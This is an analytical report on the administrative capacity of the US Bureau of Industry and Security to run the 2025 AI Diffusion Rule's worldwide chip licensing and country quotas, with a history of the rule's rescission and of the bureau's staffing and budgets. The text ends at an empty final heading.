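# Administrative capacity to run a worldwide AI chip licensing regime

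## What is the Bureau of Industry and Security, and what was the 2025 chip rule?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses and polices exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as radars and advanced semiconductors. On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the bureau issued a regulation requiring its permission to send the most powerful AI chips anywhere in the world. For more than a hundred countries, the regulation also capped the total computing power that the bureau would license. It is formally titled the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, but most people call it the diffusion rule. Companies had until May 15 to comply. On May 13, the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced that it would not enforce the rule.

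So nobody knows from experience whether the bureau could have administered the rule. The question still matters because any worldwide system of control over AI chips would need officials somewhere to do much the same work.

### The bureau and its tools

The bureau's powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It exercises them through the Export Administration Regulations, which include a list of controlled items. The fullest recent description of how the bureau works is *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

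Two offices do most of the bureau's export control work. Export Administration writes the regulations and decides license applications. Export Enforcement inspects and investigates. Its special agents have law enforcement powers, and its staff also advise exporters and identify unreliable foreign buyers for the government's restricted lists. Since fiscal year 2022, the bureau has also had an office that deals with foreign threats to American communications and information technology, such as Chinese or Russian components in internet-connected cars. That office has no part in licensing chips, but the bureau's staff and budget totals include it, which can make the export control side look larger than it is.

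An export license is case-by-case government permission to send a controlled item to a named recipient. The exporter files an application, and BIS screens it against internal watch lists. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review it, and each recommends approving the application, denying it or returning it without action. If the departments disagree, the case goes up through a dispute process. BIS then records the decision and, if it has granted the license, monitors whether the exporter follows the conditions. So the time an application takes depends on staff at the other three departments as well as at BIS.

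The regulations usually set a default outcome for license applications. Under a presumption of approval, reviewers grant the license unless they find a reason to refuse, and under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to persuade them to grant it. A "policy of denial" is harsher because it leaves the applicant little room to argue.

A license exception is a standing permission to export without an individual license if the transaction meets stated conditions. The exporter judges whether it meets them. Officials learn of the shipment only through any certificates or reports the exception requires, and sometimes only after it has happened. Exceptions save the licensing staff a great deal of work, but they rely on what companies declare.

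BIS uses end-use checks, which are visits or inquiries, to confirm that a foreign buyer is genuine and uses the goods as stated. It makes some of these checks before it decides on a license (pre-license checks) and others after the goods have arrived (post-shipment verifications). The checks are meant to catch diversion, the movement of goods to a recipient or country that was not authorized to have them. Diversion occurs, for example, when a licensed buyer in one country quietly resells a server into another.

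### What the rule required

In October 2022, BIS began requiring licenses to send AI chips to China. A year later it extended the requirement to other destinations of concern, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and to companies with a parent in an arms-embargoed country, wherever those companies operated. Shipments to most of the world still needed no license.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gave a new rationale for controlling chip exports. The earlier controls rested on a judgment that even a few advanced chips could help certain foreign militaries. Under the new rule, BIS wanted a say over any cluster large enough to train the most advanced AI models, whoever was building it. It also cited reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries where no license was required. Licensing rules that cover only some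 countries encourage buyers to purchase in the others, and BIS argued that a global requirement would give the government "visibility into the locations, end users, and end uses" of the chips. The argument is reasonable, but the government would gain that visibility only if someone read and checked the filings.

The requirement covered exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers inside a country. It also applied to chips made abroad with American technology, which matters because the leading AI chips are mostly made in Taiwan. The rule controlled the unpublished weights (learned numerical parameters) of the most advanced AI models as well.

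BIS used a measure called total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips fell under the rule and to add them up. TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. The technical notes to the control list's entry for AI chips define the measure. BIS had already rewritten that entry in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

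Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a rating of about 15,800 TPP. It performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 989 × 16 is 15,824. With 8-bit numbers it performs about 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 is 15,832. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip's rating from jumping when its owner runs it at lower precision. The rule's highest cap for one kind of approved data center operator was 5,064,000,000 TPP in a single country. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* puts that cap at 320,000 H100s, which also works out to about 15,800 TPP each (15,825). The rule applied to chips rated at 4,800 or more, less than a third of the H100's rating, and to some lower-rated chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area.

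The license requirement was the same everywhere, but how hard it was to satisfy depended on which of three groups BIS had put a country in.

Eighteen partners had nearly free access. Twelve were European: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A license exception covered companies based in any of the eighteen. The buyer had to sign a one-time certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group without authorization. The exporter had to send that certificate to BIS only if the buyer was receiving 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s. If a sale to a partner needed a license, reviewers would presume approval.

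The most restricted destinations were Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. License applications for exports to them faced a presumption of denial, and the rule kept the existing restrictions on them.

Every other country had a quota. Reviewers would presume approval until the chips licensed to that country reached a fixed total. Under the regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), they would then apply a policy of denial. The total for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) put at roughly 50,000 advanced chips. A government that gave Washington security assurances could get up to double that total.

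About 150 countries were subject to quotas, though many of them buy few such chips and would presumably never have come near their limit. BIS defined the group by exclusion, and published counts are unreliable. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* gives approximately 120, but subtraction gives more. The United Nations has 193 members. Removing the United States and the seventeen partners that are members (Taiwan is not) leaves 175. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 embargoed countries besides Macau and omits Burma, which also belongs on the list. Removing these 23 leaves 152.

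BIS treated a buyer according to both its location and where its ultimate parent company was based. For example, a Chinese-owned data center in Malaysia faced the presumption of denial that applied to China, and a Malaysian-owned one in Germany could not use the exception for partners. This closed a loophole, but it required an exporter or an official to establish who owned each buyer, which they could not tell from a shipping address.

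Large data center operators could apply to BIS for advance approval as validated end users. Approval let them receive chips without a license for each shipment, and these chips did not count against a country's quota, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. In return, operators accepted security standards, regular reporting on their chips and limits on how many they could install in particular places.

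### How the rule ended

The rule ended in practice on May 13, 2025, but remained law for another year and a half. The Commerce Department published two versions of its announcement. It wrote on its web page that it had "announced" a rescission, but in a PDF dated the day before that it had "initiated" one. Neither version changed the regulations. Felice Laird, a former Commerce official who founded a trade consultancy, told an advisory committee the following month that she would advise a company "to comply with the rules as they are published", according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025).

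The bureau submitted one replacement, a final rule, for White House review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13, according to the Chemical Facility Security News blog post *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had described the plan as rescinding portions of the diffusion rule and issuing a more streamlined framework.

Two months later, GAO's lawyers considered the press release's legal effect. Commerce told them that the diffusion rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department completed a new rulemaking. In their May 12 decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), they concluded that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect and that the blanket refusal to enforce it was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

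BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, and states that the rule "has never been enforced". The new regulation replaced the worldwide license requirement with requirements for a narrower set of countries and for data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the regulation, rather than BIS, according to the bureau's announcement (2026).

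The diffusion rule was therefore on the books for 22 months, and for the last 18, companies were legally bound by requirements that officials had been ordered to ignore. Companies could use some of its exceptions and authorizations from January 2025, but the bureau never had to refuse a license because a country had reached its quota. The decision to drop the rule also reveals little about the bureau's capacity. In the passages that GAO quotes, Commerce called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and spoke of keeping the American lead in AI. A department could object to the policy's aim in this way whether or not it had enough staff. Evidence about capacity has to come from how the bureau handled the controls it did administer.

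### What running it would have meant

Whether the bureau could have run the rule depends on whether it could have done four jobs: decide applications, keep count, check recipients and punish breaches. It could have failed at any one of these while doing the others well.

Officials can fail at deciding applications by taking too long or by approving them without proper examination. BIS expected the rule to add little paperwork. In the rule's statement of costs, it estimated that companies would file 800 more submissions and that each application would take about half an hour to file. Those figures cover only the burden on companies. An official who has to trace the ownership of a data center in a country the bureau rarely deals with may need far longer than the applicant spent on the form.

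To enforce a quota, officials also have to keep a running total for each country. If the total is too high, they will turn away buyers who are entitled to chips, and if it is too low, they will license more computing power than the rule allows. Even an accurate total would cover only the chips that exporters had declared, so it would miss smuggled ones.

Without checks on recipients, the bureau could decide every application on time and still not know whether the servers were in the building named on the license. A check that finds an empty building achieves little unless an agent is free to open a case and the case ends in a penalty large enough to deter other sellers.

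Of the bureau's two arms, Export Administration handles applications and the totals that come from them, while Export Enforcement handles inspections and investigations. A licensing officer cannot stand in for a special agent, so spare capacity in one arm would have done little to relieve a shortage in the other.

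## What would officials have had to do to run the country quotas?

BIS described the quotas in both the preamble, which explains the rule, and the regulatory text, which has legal force. The two differ on several points that would have mattered to anyone tracking how much of each quota had been used. The regulatory text would take precedence, but exporters plan from both, so officials would have had to tell them which reading to follow.

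### Keeping the count

Every quota country, from India to Tonga, got the same 790 million TPP. An exporter had to file a separate application for each country, state the order's total TPP (the sum of the individual chips' ratings), and attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract, which could be conditional on getting the license. An official would check the total against the purchase order and compare it with what remained of the country's quota. If the application passed review by the other departments, the official would add the licensed amount to the country's total. BIS set up a page on its website for a dashboard of these totals and promised to update it regularly.

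To stop companies from reserving quota for chips they might never buy, BIS would generally have licensed no more than the quantity on the purchase order, and a license would generally have lasted one year instead of the usual four. Officials would therefore have had to handle repeat requests, since a company building a data center in stages over three years would probably have had to apply several times or ask for extensions.

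Poland, for example, is a member of the European Union, but BIS left it out of the partner group. Its quota would have covered about 49,900 H100s, or about 21,900 of a newer chip rated at 36,000 TPP. Suppose three hypothetical buyers applied one after another.

| Application | Order | TPP requested | Polish total if approved | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20,000 H100s | 316,480,000 | 316,480,000 | 473,520,000 |
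| Second | 10,000 chips at 36,000 TPP | 360,000,000 | 676,480,000 | 113,520,000 |
| Third | 8,000 H100s | 126,592,000 | 803,072,000 | None (13,072,000 over) |

The first two applications would have been easy to decide because officials would have presumed approval for both. Together, the buyers would have used 86 percent of Poland's three-year quota. The second would have used more of it than the first, despite buying half as many chips. Because BIS fixed the quota in TPP for the whole period, fewer chips of each new generation would have filled it.

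The third buyer wants 8,000 H100s, but only 7,173 remain in the quota. Under the regulation, officials presume approval "up to" the quota and apply a policy of denial after the country has met it, but BIS did not say how to handle an order that would exceed the quota. Officials could license 7,173 chips and refuse the other 827, which might leave the buyer with a contract it could not fulfill. They could refuse the whole order, but then a rival who applied later for 5,000 chips would get them. Or they could approve all 8,000 because the quota was not yet full when the application arrived.

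It also did not say what should happen when several applications were under review at once. The total changes only when officials grant a license, so room in the quota would go to the application that cleared review first, even if another had been waiting longer. Officials could have avoided this by reserving room from the day of filing, but then every weak or abandoned application would have kept room from other buyers until someone closed it. Either method could work, but the bureau would have had to choose one, publish it and apply it consistently, because companies that lost out when a quota was nearly full would have had good reason to complain.

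Officials would also have had to administer the larger quotas for countries whose governments gave security assurances. The Departments of State and Commerce would have led the negotiations, and BIS would then have added each country to a published list, which was empty when the rule came out. BIS set a maximum increase but no scale, so officials would have had to decide how much to raise each country's quota.

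An ordinary license application could also start such a negotiation. BIS told applicants who wanted to exceed the quota to say so on the application and to supply contact details for the foreign officials who could give the assurances. The third Polish buyer would presumably have done this. BIS and the Departments of State, Energy and Defense were also to review the quotas for later years annually.

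### Licensed, shipped or installed

BIS gave three different descriptions of what counted toward a country's quota. It described the quota as a limit on the country's "installed base", meaning the chips in place there. In the regulatory text, it told officials to add up the TPP they had licensed since the start of 2025 and to leave out anything exported earlier. In the preamble, it wrote that exports and re-exports would count from the rule's effective date, January 13, 2025.

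The total of licensed chips would have differed from the total of exported chips from the start. Companies did not have to comply with the new license requirement until May 15, so a Polish buyer who took delivery of 5,000 H100s in March would not have needed a license. That delivery would have added 79 million TPP, a tenth of the quota, to the total of exported chips but nothing to the total of licensed ones. To count it, officials would have had to find the shipment in customs data or ask the seller.

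Another discrepancy looks like a drafting slip. BIS made clear in the regulatory text, and elsewhere in the preamble, that each country's total was cumulative, but in one passage of the preamble it wrote that it would total the chips licensed to each country "in a given calendar year". If the count restarted every January, a country could receive three times its quota by the end of 2027.

Counting licenses was a sensible choice because the bureau would have had the numbers in its own files. Finding out what was installed in some 150 countries would have required inspections or reports from every buyer. However, a license is only a permission, so counting licenses would not have shown what happened to the chips afterward.

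An exporter may never ship the chips it has a license for. Suppose the first Polish buyer loses its financing and its license for 20,000 H100s expires unused. Those chips still take up 40 percent of Poland's quota, because BIS did not write a procedure for subtracting them. An official could correct the total by hand, but would first have to learn that the chips had not shipped. The Automated Export System, in which exporters declare shipments leaving the United States, would help only with chips that pass through the country, and many would go straight from a factory in Asia to the buyer. The simplest remedy would have been for BIS to make reporting unused licenses a condition of each license.

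Chips also move after delivery. Suppose the first buyer does receive its 20,000 H100s and later sells 5,000 of them to another Polish company. The rule required a license for such a transfer within the country. Under the method in the regulatory text, officials would add the 5,000 chips to Poland's total a second time, although no new chips had entered Poland. If the buyer instead moved the 5,000 chips to the Czech Republic, the Czech total would rise and the Polish total would stay the same.

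BIS tried to deal with this in the preamble, where it wrote that chips subject to "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale" would no longer count toward the quota. Officials following that sentence would subtract the 5,000 chips from the seller's side in both cases, and the totals would be correct. However, BIS included this rule in the regulatory text only for the caps on validated end users, not in the paragraph on country quotas. It also required validated end users, but not ordinary license holders, to report such changes.

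The preamble's version has a worse problem than missing data, because "loss" could include theft. If 5,000 chips vanished from a Polish warehouse and ended up in China, subtracting them would free room in the quota for 5,000 replacements. To prevent that, an official would have had to investigate how the chips were lost before adjusting the total.

Foreign ownership complicates the count further. A German company building a data center in Warsaw would draw on Poland's quota, since BIS said in its FAQ that licensed chips count against the host country. It is less clear how officials should treat the company's application once that quota is full, because two paragraphs of the regulation apply to it. Under the first, officials presume approval for any company based in a partner country, but under the next, they apply a policy of denial to deliveries in a country with a full quota.

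A Polish company building in Frankfurt has the reverse problem. Officials presume approval because the delivery is to Germany, a partner country, but the buyer's parent is in a quota country, so the quota paragraph applies too. Germany has no quota to charge. The most natural reading is probably that officials would approve the sale without charging it to any quota, but they would have needed guidance to that effect.

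All of these gaps are fixable, and agencies often fix gaps like them by publishing guidance in a rule's first year. The people who write the rules would have had to do this work, and some of them would also have been answering exporters' questions.

### Sales that needed no license

BIS wrote several license exceptions so that licensing officers would not have to review routine sales, and chips shipped under them did not count toward the country quotas. Each exception still required some work from officials.

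The exception for small orders let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. It covered buyers everywhere except Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, unless the buyer's parent company was based in one of those places. The exporter had to ship directly to the buyer, without a distributor. Before the sale, the buyer had to sign a certificate that it had not yet reached its limit for the year, and the exporter had to email a copy to BIS within 30 days of shipping. For shipments of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, the exporter also had to email BIS beforehand. A buyer that reached the annual limit had to send an email saying so.

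Officials would formally have had nothing to decide, but only the bureau would have been able to add up each buyer's purchases, because only it would receive emails from everyone involved. The limit applied to each buyer across all its suppliers, and no supplier could see what the others had sold. It also applied to the ultimate parent company, so subsidiaries in Warsaw, Prague and Bucharest would share one allowance.

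The certificates would have been a poor basis for totaling chip shipments. The form in the BIS regulation includes a general description of the goods and their classification on the control list, but not the number of chips. For orders below 3.2 million TPP, the certificate might be the only document the exporter sends. A buyer could reach 95 percent of the annual limit through eight shipments just under that size without BIS receiving any advance notice.

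The certificate's wording has a gap too. According to the preamble, the buyer would also certify that the new order would not take it over the limit, but the form in the regulatory text has no such statement. A buyer who had already received 26 million TPP could order 10 million more and truthfully sign the form, even though the purchase would break the rule.

Even the advance notice gave officials little chance to act, because the exporter could email it and ship the same day without waiting for an answer. Under another exception, however, exporters sending certain less sensitive chips to China and other embargoed destinations had to notify BIS at least 25 days ahead. The diffusion rule added questions to that filing, such as how large a computing cluster the chips would join and what other approvals the buyer had received in the past year. BIS expected the extra information to speed up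 its reviews.

Ten buyers in Poland, each using the exception in full for three years, would receive 807 million TPP, more than the country's entire quota. If the buyers were ten universities, the exception would be working as BIS intended, because no single university would have enough chips to train a leading model. But one owner could use ten shell companies to buy the same amount, about 51,000 H100s, without a license. To catch this, someone at BIS would have had to check the certificates for shared addresses, directors or bank accounts, and the rule did not assign that job to anyone.

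The exception for partner countries would have generated far fewer filings. In one paragraph of the regulation, BIS told exporters to submit the buyer's one-time certificate before any use of the exception, but a later paragraph requires this only for buyers that reach 253 million TPP. The threshold is cumulative, and BIS did not explain how an exporter should know what a customer had bought from other suppliers. A Japanese company that bought 100 million TPP from each of three suppliers would pass the threshold, but none of the suppliers could tell from their own sales.

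Eligibility for this exception depended on ownership, which can change. A buyer signed once and could then keep receiving chips. If an investor from a quota country later bought the company, the company would no longer qualify, but BIS had not required anyone to report the change of owner. Officials would have had to track corporate takeovers in eighteen countries or rely on exporters to track them.

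BIS meant the manufacturing exception to protect supply chains. Chips often cross several borders for packaging, testing and assembly into servers before they reach a customer, and each step could otherwise have needed a license. The exception covered private companies that developed, produced or stored the chips, as long as they did not use them to train AI models and the finished products were not bound for an embargoed destination.

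Officials would have received almost no information here. Companies had to keep records of the chips entering and leaving each facility and update them at least every six months, but did not have to submit them. To check whether a warehouse in Malaysia held the 3,000 servers its records showed, an official would have had to request the records and have someone count the servers on site. Moving a chip from the warehouse to a data center next door would have required a license or another exception. If officials licensed the move, the chip would then have counted against Malaysia's quota, but BIS would have depended on the company to say when a chip left the warehouse.

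### Data center operators approved in advance

The country quotas were small compared with what BIS would have let approved operators install. At the start of 2025, a national validated end user could have had up to 633 million TPP installed in one country, equivalent to about 40,000 H100s. The cap rose by about 20,000 H100s a quarter until early 2026 and by about 50,000 a quarter after that, reaching about 320,000 in 2027. By then, a single operator could have held more than six times the host country's quota, and BIS allowed several operators in the same country.

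BIS wrote that the country quotas would encourage companies to qualify as validated end users. Once a country's quota was full, buyers would therefore have applied for that status instead of for licenses, and each of those applications took the bureau much more checking.

BIS created two versions of the status. A company based in the United States or one of the eighteen partner countries could become a universal validated end user, and a single approval would let it build data centers anywhere except Macau and the embargoed countries. BIS planned to decide complete applications within 30 days. Officials would have had to check that the company had no ties to certain foreign military or intelligence bodies and did not depend on advanced Chinese chips or networking equipment. They would also have had to consider its ownership, human rights record and security plans. The 30 days would start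 only when the application was complete, which would have given officials some control over the deadline.

The approval came with continuing duties. Under the regulatory text that AGORA reproduces, a universal validated end user had to give BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new data center and 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. BIS could impose license requirements on such a move, so an official had to read the notice in time to object. BIS would also update the list of approved locations in the Code of Federal Regulations whenever a company opened a site. Companies could use their authorization letters in the meantime, which suggests that BIS expected delays in updating the list.

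A universal validated end user could place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the partner countries and the United States, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. An American one also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States.

An American company that owned the equivalent of 1 million H100s could put up to 7 percent of them, or 70,000, in Poland, well above the 49,900 in Poland's quota. To check that the company was within the limit, officials would have had to verify its worldwide total, including every chip in its American data centers and those of its parents and subsidiaries. The percentage could also change without any export. If the company had 70,000 in Poland and retired the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in Ohio, its Polish share would rise from 7 percent to 7.8 percent. BIS prohibited companies from transferring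 or installing more than the limit, and officials would have had to decide whether a company that exceeded it this way was in breach.

National validated end user status required a separate approval for each country. It was the only version of the status open to companies based in quota countries, and BIS set no deadline for deciding their applications. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed the status. A company planning sites in Poland, Romania and Greece would have filed three applications, and a contractor running those sites would have had to file its own.

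These applicants had to hand over more information, including lists of current and potential customers, and explain how they could verify that the chips had stayed in the approved country. AGORA's copy of the rule gives "ping times to nearby secure servers" as an example. A ping is a short message that a computer answers automatically. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a thousandth of a second, so if the reply arrives within two thousandths of a second, the chip is at most about 200 kilometers away. An official would have had to judge whether the company's version of this test was sound, which is an unusual skill for a licensing officer.

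The rule is unclear on whether Washington also needed an agreement with each host government. In one section, BIS wrote that it "may" seek government assurances before approving a national validated end user, but in the guidelines at the end, it made a government-to-government arrangement a condition of eligibility. If the arrangement was required, no company could have used the program in a quota country until diplomats had negotiated one.

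Once approved, operators would have had to report four times a year. Every January 15 and July 15, they had to submit an inventory of the chips they had received, with dates, and national validated end users had to add a list of customers. Every February 1 and August 1, they had to submit a second report listing their chips by facility, including any they had lost, moved or resold. Companies that re-exported chips to them also had to report twice a year. With fifty approved operators, officials could have received two hundred reports a year from the operators alone, in two periods of a few weeks each.

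BIS instructed applicants and operators to send these documents to a room in the Commerce Department's headquarters and to "mark the package" with the type of request or report. If the documents arrived on paper, or as files in whatever format each company preferred, staff would have had to enter the figures into a database before anyone could compare them with the caps. The caps changed every quarter, but reports were due only every six months. A company that exceeded its limit in February 2025 could have been back within it by April, when the limit rose, and officials would not have seen the first inventory until July. They could still have found the breach from the delivery dates, but only by checking each company's deliveries against the cap in force at the time.

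A company's change of status would also have affected the country total. In its FAQ, BIS gave the example of a company that buys chips under license and then becomes a national validated end user. The company's later purchases would not have counted toward the country's total, but BIS did not settle whether its earlier ones should be subtracted. If the first Polish buyer had gained this status, subtracting its earlier purchases would have made room for other buyers in Poland to get another 20,000 H100s.

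BIS handed some of the checking to private auditors. Operators had to meet the security standards that the American government applies to its most sensitive unclassified cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. This relieved BIS of assessing the physical and computer security of data centers, which takes specialists that a licensing office is unlikely to have. The assessors checked only security, however, and BIS kept the right to review records and visit sites to confirm the number of chips in the building.

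### The paperwork estimate

The estimate of 800 more submissions comes from the preamble's section on the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires federal agencies to estimate how much time the public will spend on their forms. BIS expected the increase to fit within the totals that the White House budget office had already approved for BIS's existing forms. It allowed 29.6 minutes for a license application, and an average of 1.5 hours for a submission under a license exception, 3 minutes for a shipment declaration and less than a minute for record-keeping.

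Companies would spend about 395 hours on the 800 submissions if all were license applications, and 1,200 hours if all were submissions under exceptions. Either total, for the entire industry, is less than one person's working year.

BIS did not explain how it had arrived at 800 or break the number down. The figure is not absurd as an estimate of license applications alone. If all 800 concerned quota countries, they would average about five per country, and many countries would have had none. BIS had also given the largest buyers a way to avoid individual licenses.

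The estimate looks much too low to cover everything companies would have had to send in. Beside the figure for license exceptions, BIS noted that submissions "are rarely required". That may have been true of its older exceptions, but the new one for small orders required a certificate after every shipment. Three hundred buyers taking three shipments a year would have produced 900 certificates, more than the whole estimate. That section's list of forms also has no separate entry for applications from validated end users or for their twice-yearly reports. A validated end user application, with its customer lists, ownership records and security plans, would have taken far longer than half an hour to prepare.

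The Biden administration nevertheless presented the rule as a simplification. Global Relay's *New US framework for AI diffusion, and pact to share info* repeated the official description, that it would streamline licensing hurdles for both large and small chip orders. The effect would have depended on the rules a buyer already faced. A university in the United Arab Emirates, where sales of these chips had required a license since 2023, could have bought up to 1,700 H100s a year with a certificate, which would have simplified the process for both the university and the official who would otherwise have handled its application. A university in Poland had needed no license, but would have had to sign a certificate for the same purchase and apply for a license for a larger one.

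The rule's effect on large orders would also have varied. An American cloud company with data centers in the Gulf could have replaced a series of licenses with one approval, but it would have had to accept limits on its operations worldwide. The same company had needed no licenses for its data centers in Poland before the rule. Since most countries had needed no licenses for these chips, the rule would have added steps for most of the world's buyers and removed them for a minority.

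Companies objected to the rule both before and after it was published. *The Parting Blow*, a client summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that many in the American technology industry had warned the rule would disrupt and harm US companies. That complaint is about more than paperwork, and a company could make it even if the licensing process ran perfectly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) received 67 public comments on the published rule.

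BIS asked for those comments by May 15, 2025, the same day companies had to start complying. If the administration had kept the rule, licensing officers would have begun applying the quotas before their colleagues had finished reading exporters' objections.

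## How many people and how much money did the bureau have?

In fiscal year 2024, which ended about three months before BIS issued the diffusion rule, the bureau had a budget of $191 million and funding for 585 positions. Export Administration, the arm that would have decided applications and kept the country totals, had only 218 of those positions, one more than it had in 2013.

### Growth before the rule

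GAO tracked the bureau's growth using staffing and funding totals for fiscal years 2013 through 2024 from BIS's budget submissions to Congress. It compared these totals with the bureau's own data and discussed any differences with officials. The staffing totals are for funded positions, including vacant ones. The American fiscal year begins on October 1 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends.

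Over those years Congress roughly doubled the bureau's annual appropriation, from about $94 million to $191 million. Adjusted for inflation, the increase was about $66 million in 2024 dollars, or 52 percent. The starting figure was a little low because Congress had taken back $8.2 million in 2013. About 60 percent of the increase came in fiscal 2022 and 2023, and the bureau spent it mainly on export controls against Russia after the invasion of Ukraine and on the new office for threats to American communications and information technology.

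That office received 104 of the 182 positions the bureau gained, or 57 percent. Export Enforcement grew from 171 positions to 247. Export Administration gained one, and its share of the bureau's positions fell from 54 percent to 37 percent. Over roughly the same period, the license applications it processed rose by about half, and in 2020 it took over licensing many firearms exports from the State Department.

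At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of the bureau's 585 positions were vacant, including 14 in Export Administration, which left about 204 people there. The bureau had kept that number up with one-time money. In 2022 Congress gave the bureau $22 million in a special appropriation for Ukraine, and it used some of the money to hire 57 temporary employees. It later moved 56 of them into vacant permanent jobs, 30 of them in Export Administration.

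### What Congress has provided since

The bureau would have started running the diffusion rule without any new money. In March 2025, Congress extended the 2024 funding level through the end of fiscal 2025. The White House budget office also announced that month that it would block about $3 billion in emergency funds across the government. About $20 million of that was the bureau's, according to Axios. Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, said the bureau's share was more than 10 percent of its budget. The bureau therefore probably had closer to $171 million to spend in 2025 than the enacted $191 million.

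| Fiscal year | Stage | Amount for BIS | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Enacted | $191 million | 585 |
| 2025 | Enacted (extension of 2024) | $191 million | Not stated |
| 2026 | Administration's request | $303 million | 830 |
| 2026 | House committee bill | $303 million | Not stated |
| 2026 | Senate committee bill | $211 million | Not stated |
| 2026 | Enacted | $235 million | Not stated |
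| 2027 | Administration's request | $450 million | 1,077 |
| 2027 | House committee bill | $450 million | Not stated |
| 2027 | Senate committee draft | $414.2 million | Not stated |

The position totals come from the administration's budget documents, because Congress mostly appropriates a sum of money and leaves hiring to the bureau.

The administration requested $303 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security in the bureau's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*. This was $112 million more than the year before, and the administration described it as the largest funding increase in the bureau's history. The House committee agreed to the full amount, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). Three days later, the Senate committee approved an increase of only $20 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding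 Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). The final bill gave the bureau $235 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, an increase of $44 million, or 23 percent, over the year before.

The administration asked for $450 million for 2027, nearly double the 2026 level, and both appropriations committees have backed large increases. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* provides the full amount. The committee approved the bill on May 13, 2026, by 32 votes to 28, according to its announcement (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its text on November 12. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $414.2 million for the bureau, which would be a 76 percent increase.

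As of early December 2026, neither bill had become law. Congress had passed a stopgap on September 1 that ran to December 11, and Trapnell (2026) reported in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that another stopgap was the most likely next step. Stopgaps generally hold agencies at their existing funding levels, so the bureau was still operating at its 2026 level. The White House had reportedly suggested a new end date of March 31, which would mean that half of fiscal 2027 would be over before the bureau could count on its increase.

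### Enforcement got most of the new money

Most of the new positions the administration has requested are in enforcement. Its 2026 request would have nearly doubled Export Enforcement and added 19 people to Export Administration.

| Part of BIS | 2013 positions | 2024 positions | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Administration | 217 | 218 | 237 |
| Export Enforcement | 171 | 247 | 473 |
| Management, including the communications technology office | 15 | 120 | 120 |
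| Total | 403 | 585 | 830 |

Of the $112 million increase in that request, $106 million was for enforcement. The 19 new jobs in Export Administration were for engineers, and the budget listed them under "Supporting Enforcement Operations".

Most of Congress's smaller increase also seems to have gone to enforcement. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that Export Enforcement had $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal 2026 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). In 2024 it had $86 million and 247 positions. Enforcement received about $36 million of the $44 million that Congress added, and 52 more positions. Some press coverage has described the 2026 money as paying for hundreds of new enforcement jobs, which is closer to what the administration requested than to what it got.

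The 2027 request would increase Export Enforcement's budget by $179 million, to $301 million, and bring its staff to 669 positions. That increase is 83 percent of all the new money. The new jobs include 290 more enforcement agents in the United States, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026). Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee the agents would pay for themselves through fines. That argument doesn't apply to licensing officers, who bring in no fines.

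Export Administration would get $11.7 million and 38 engineers for its export control work. Kessler testified that the engineers would support enforcement by making the technical assessments and licensing determinations that cases depend on. A licensing determination is a finding on whether a transaction needed a license, often made after the fact. Engineers doing that work full time would not be deciding applications for new shipments, although the bureau could presumably move some of them to licensing if a backlog grew.

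If Congress had approved the 2026 request in full, the bureau would have had much more capacity to investigate smuggled shipments under the diffusion rule, but hardly any more to decide who could buy chips in countries such as Poland.

### Tariffs and other duties

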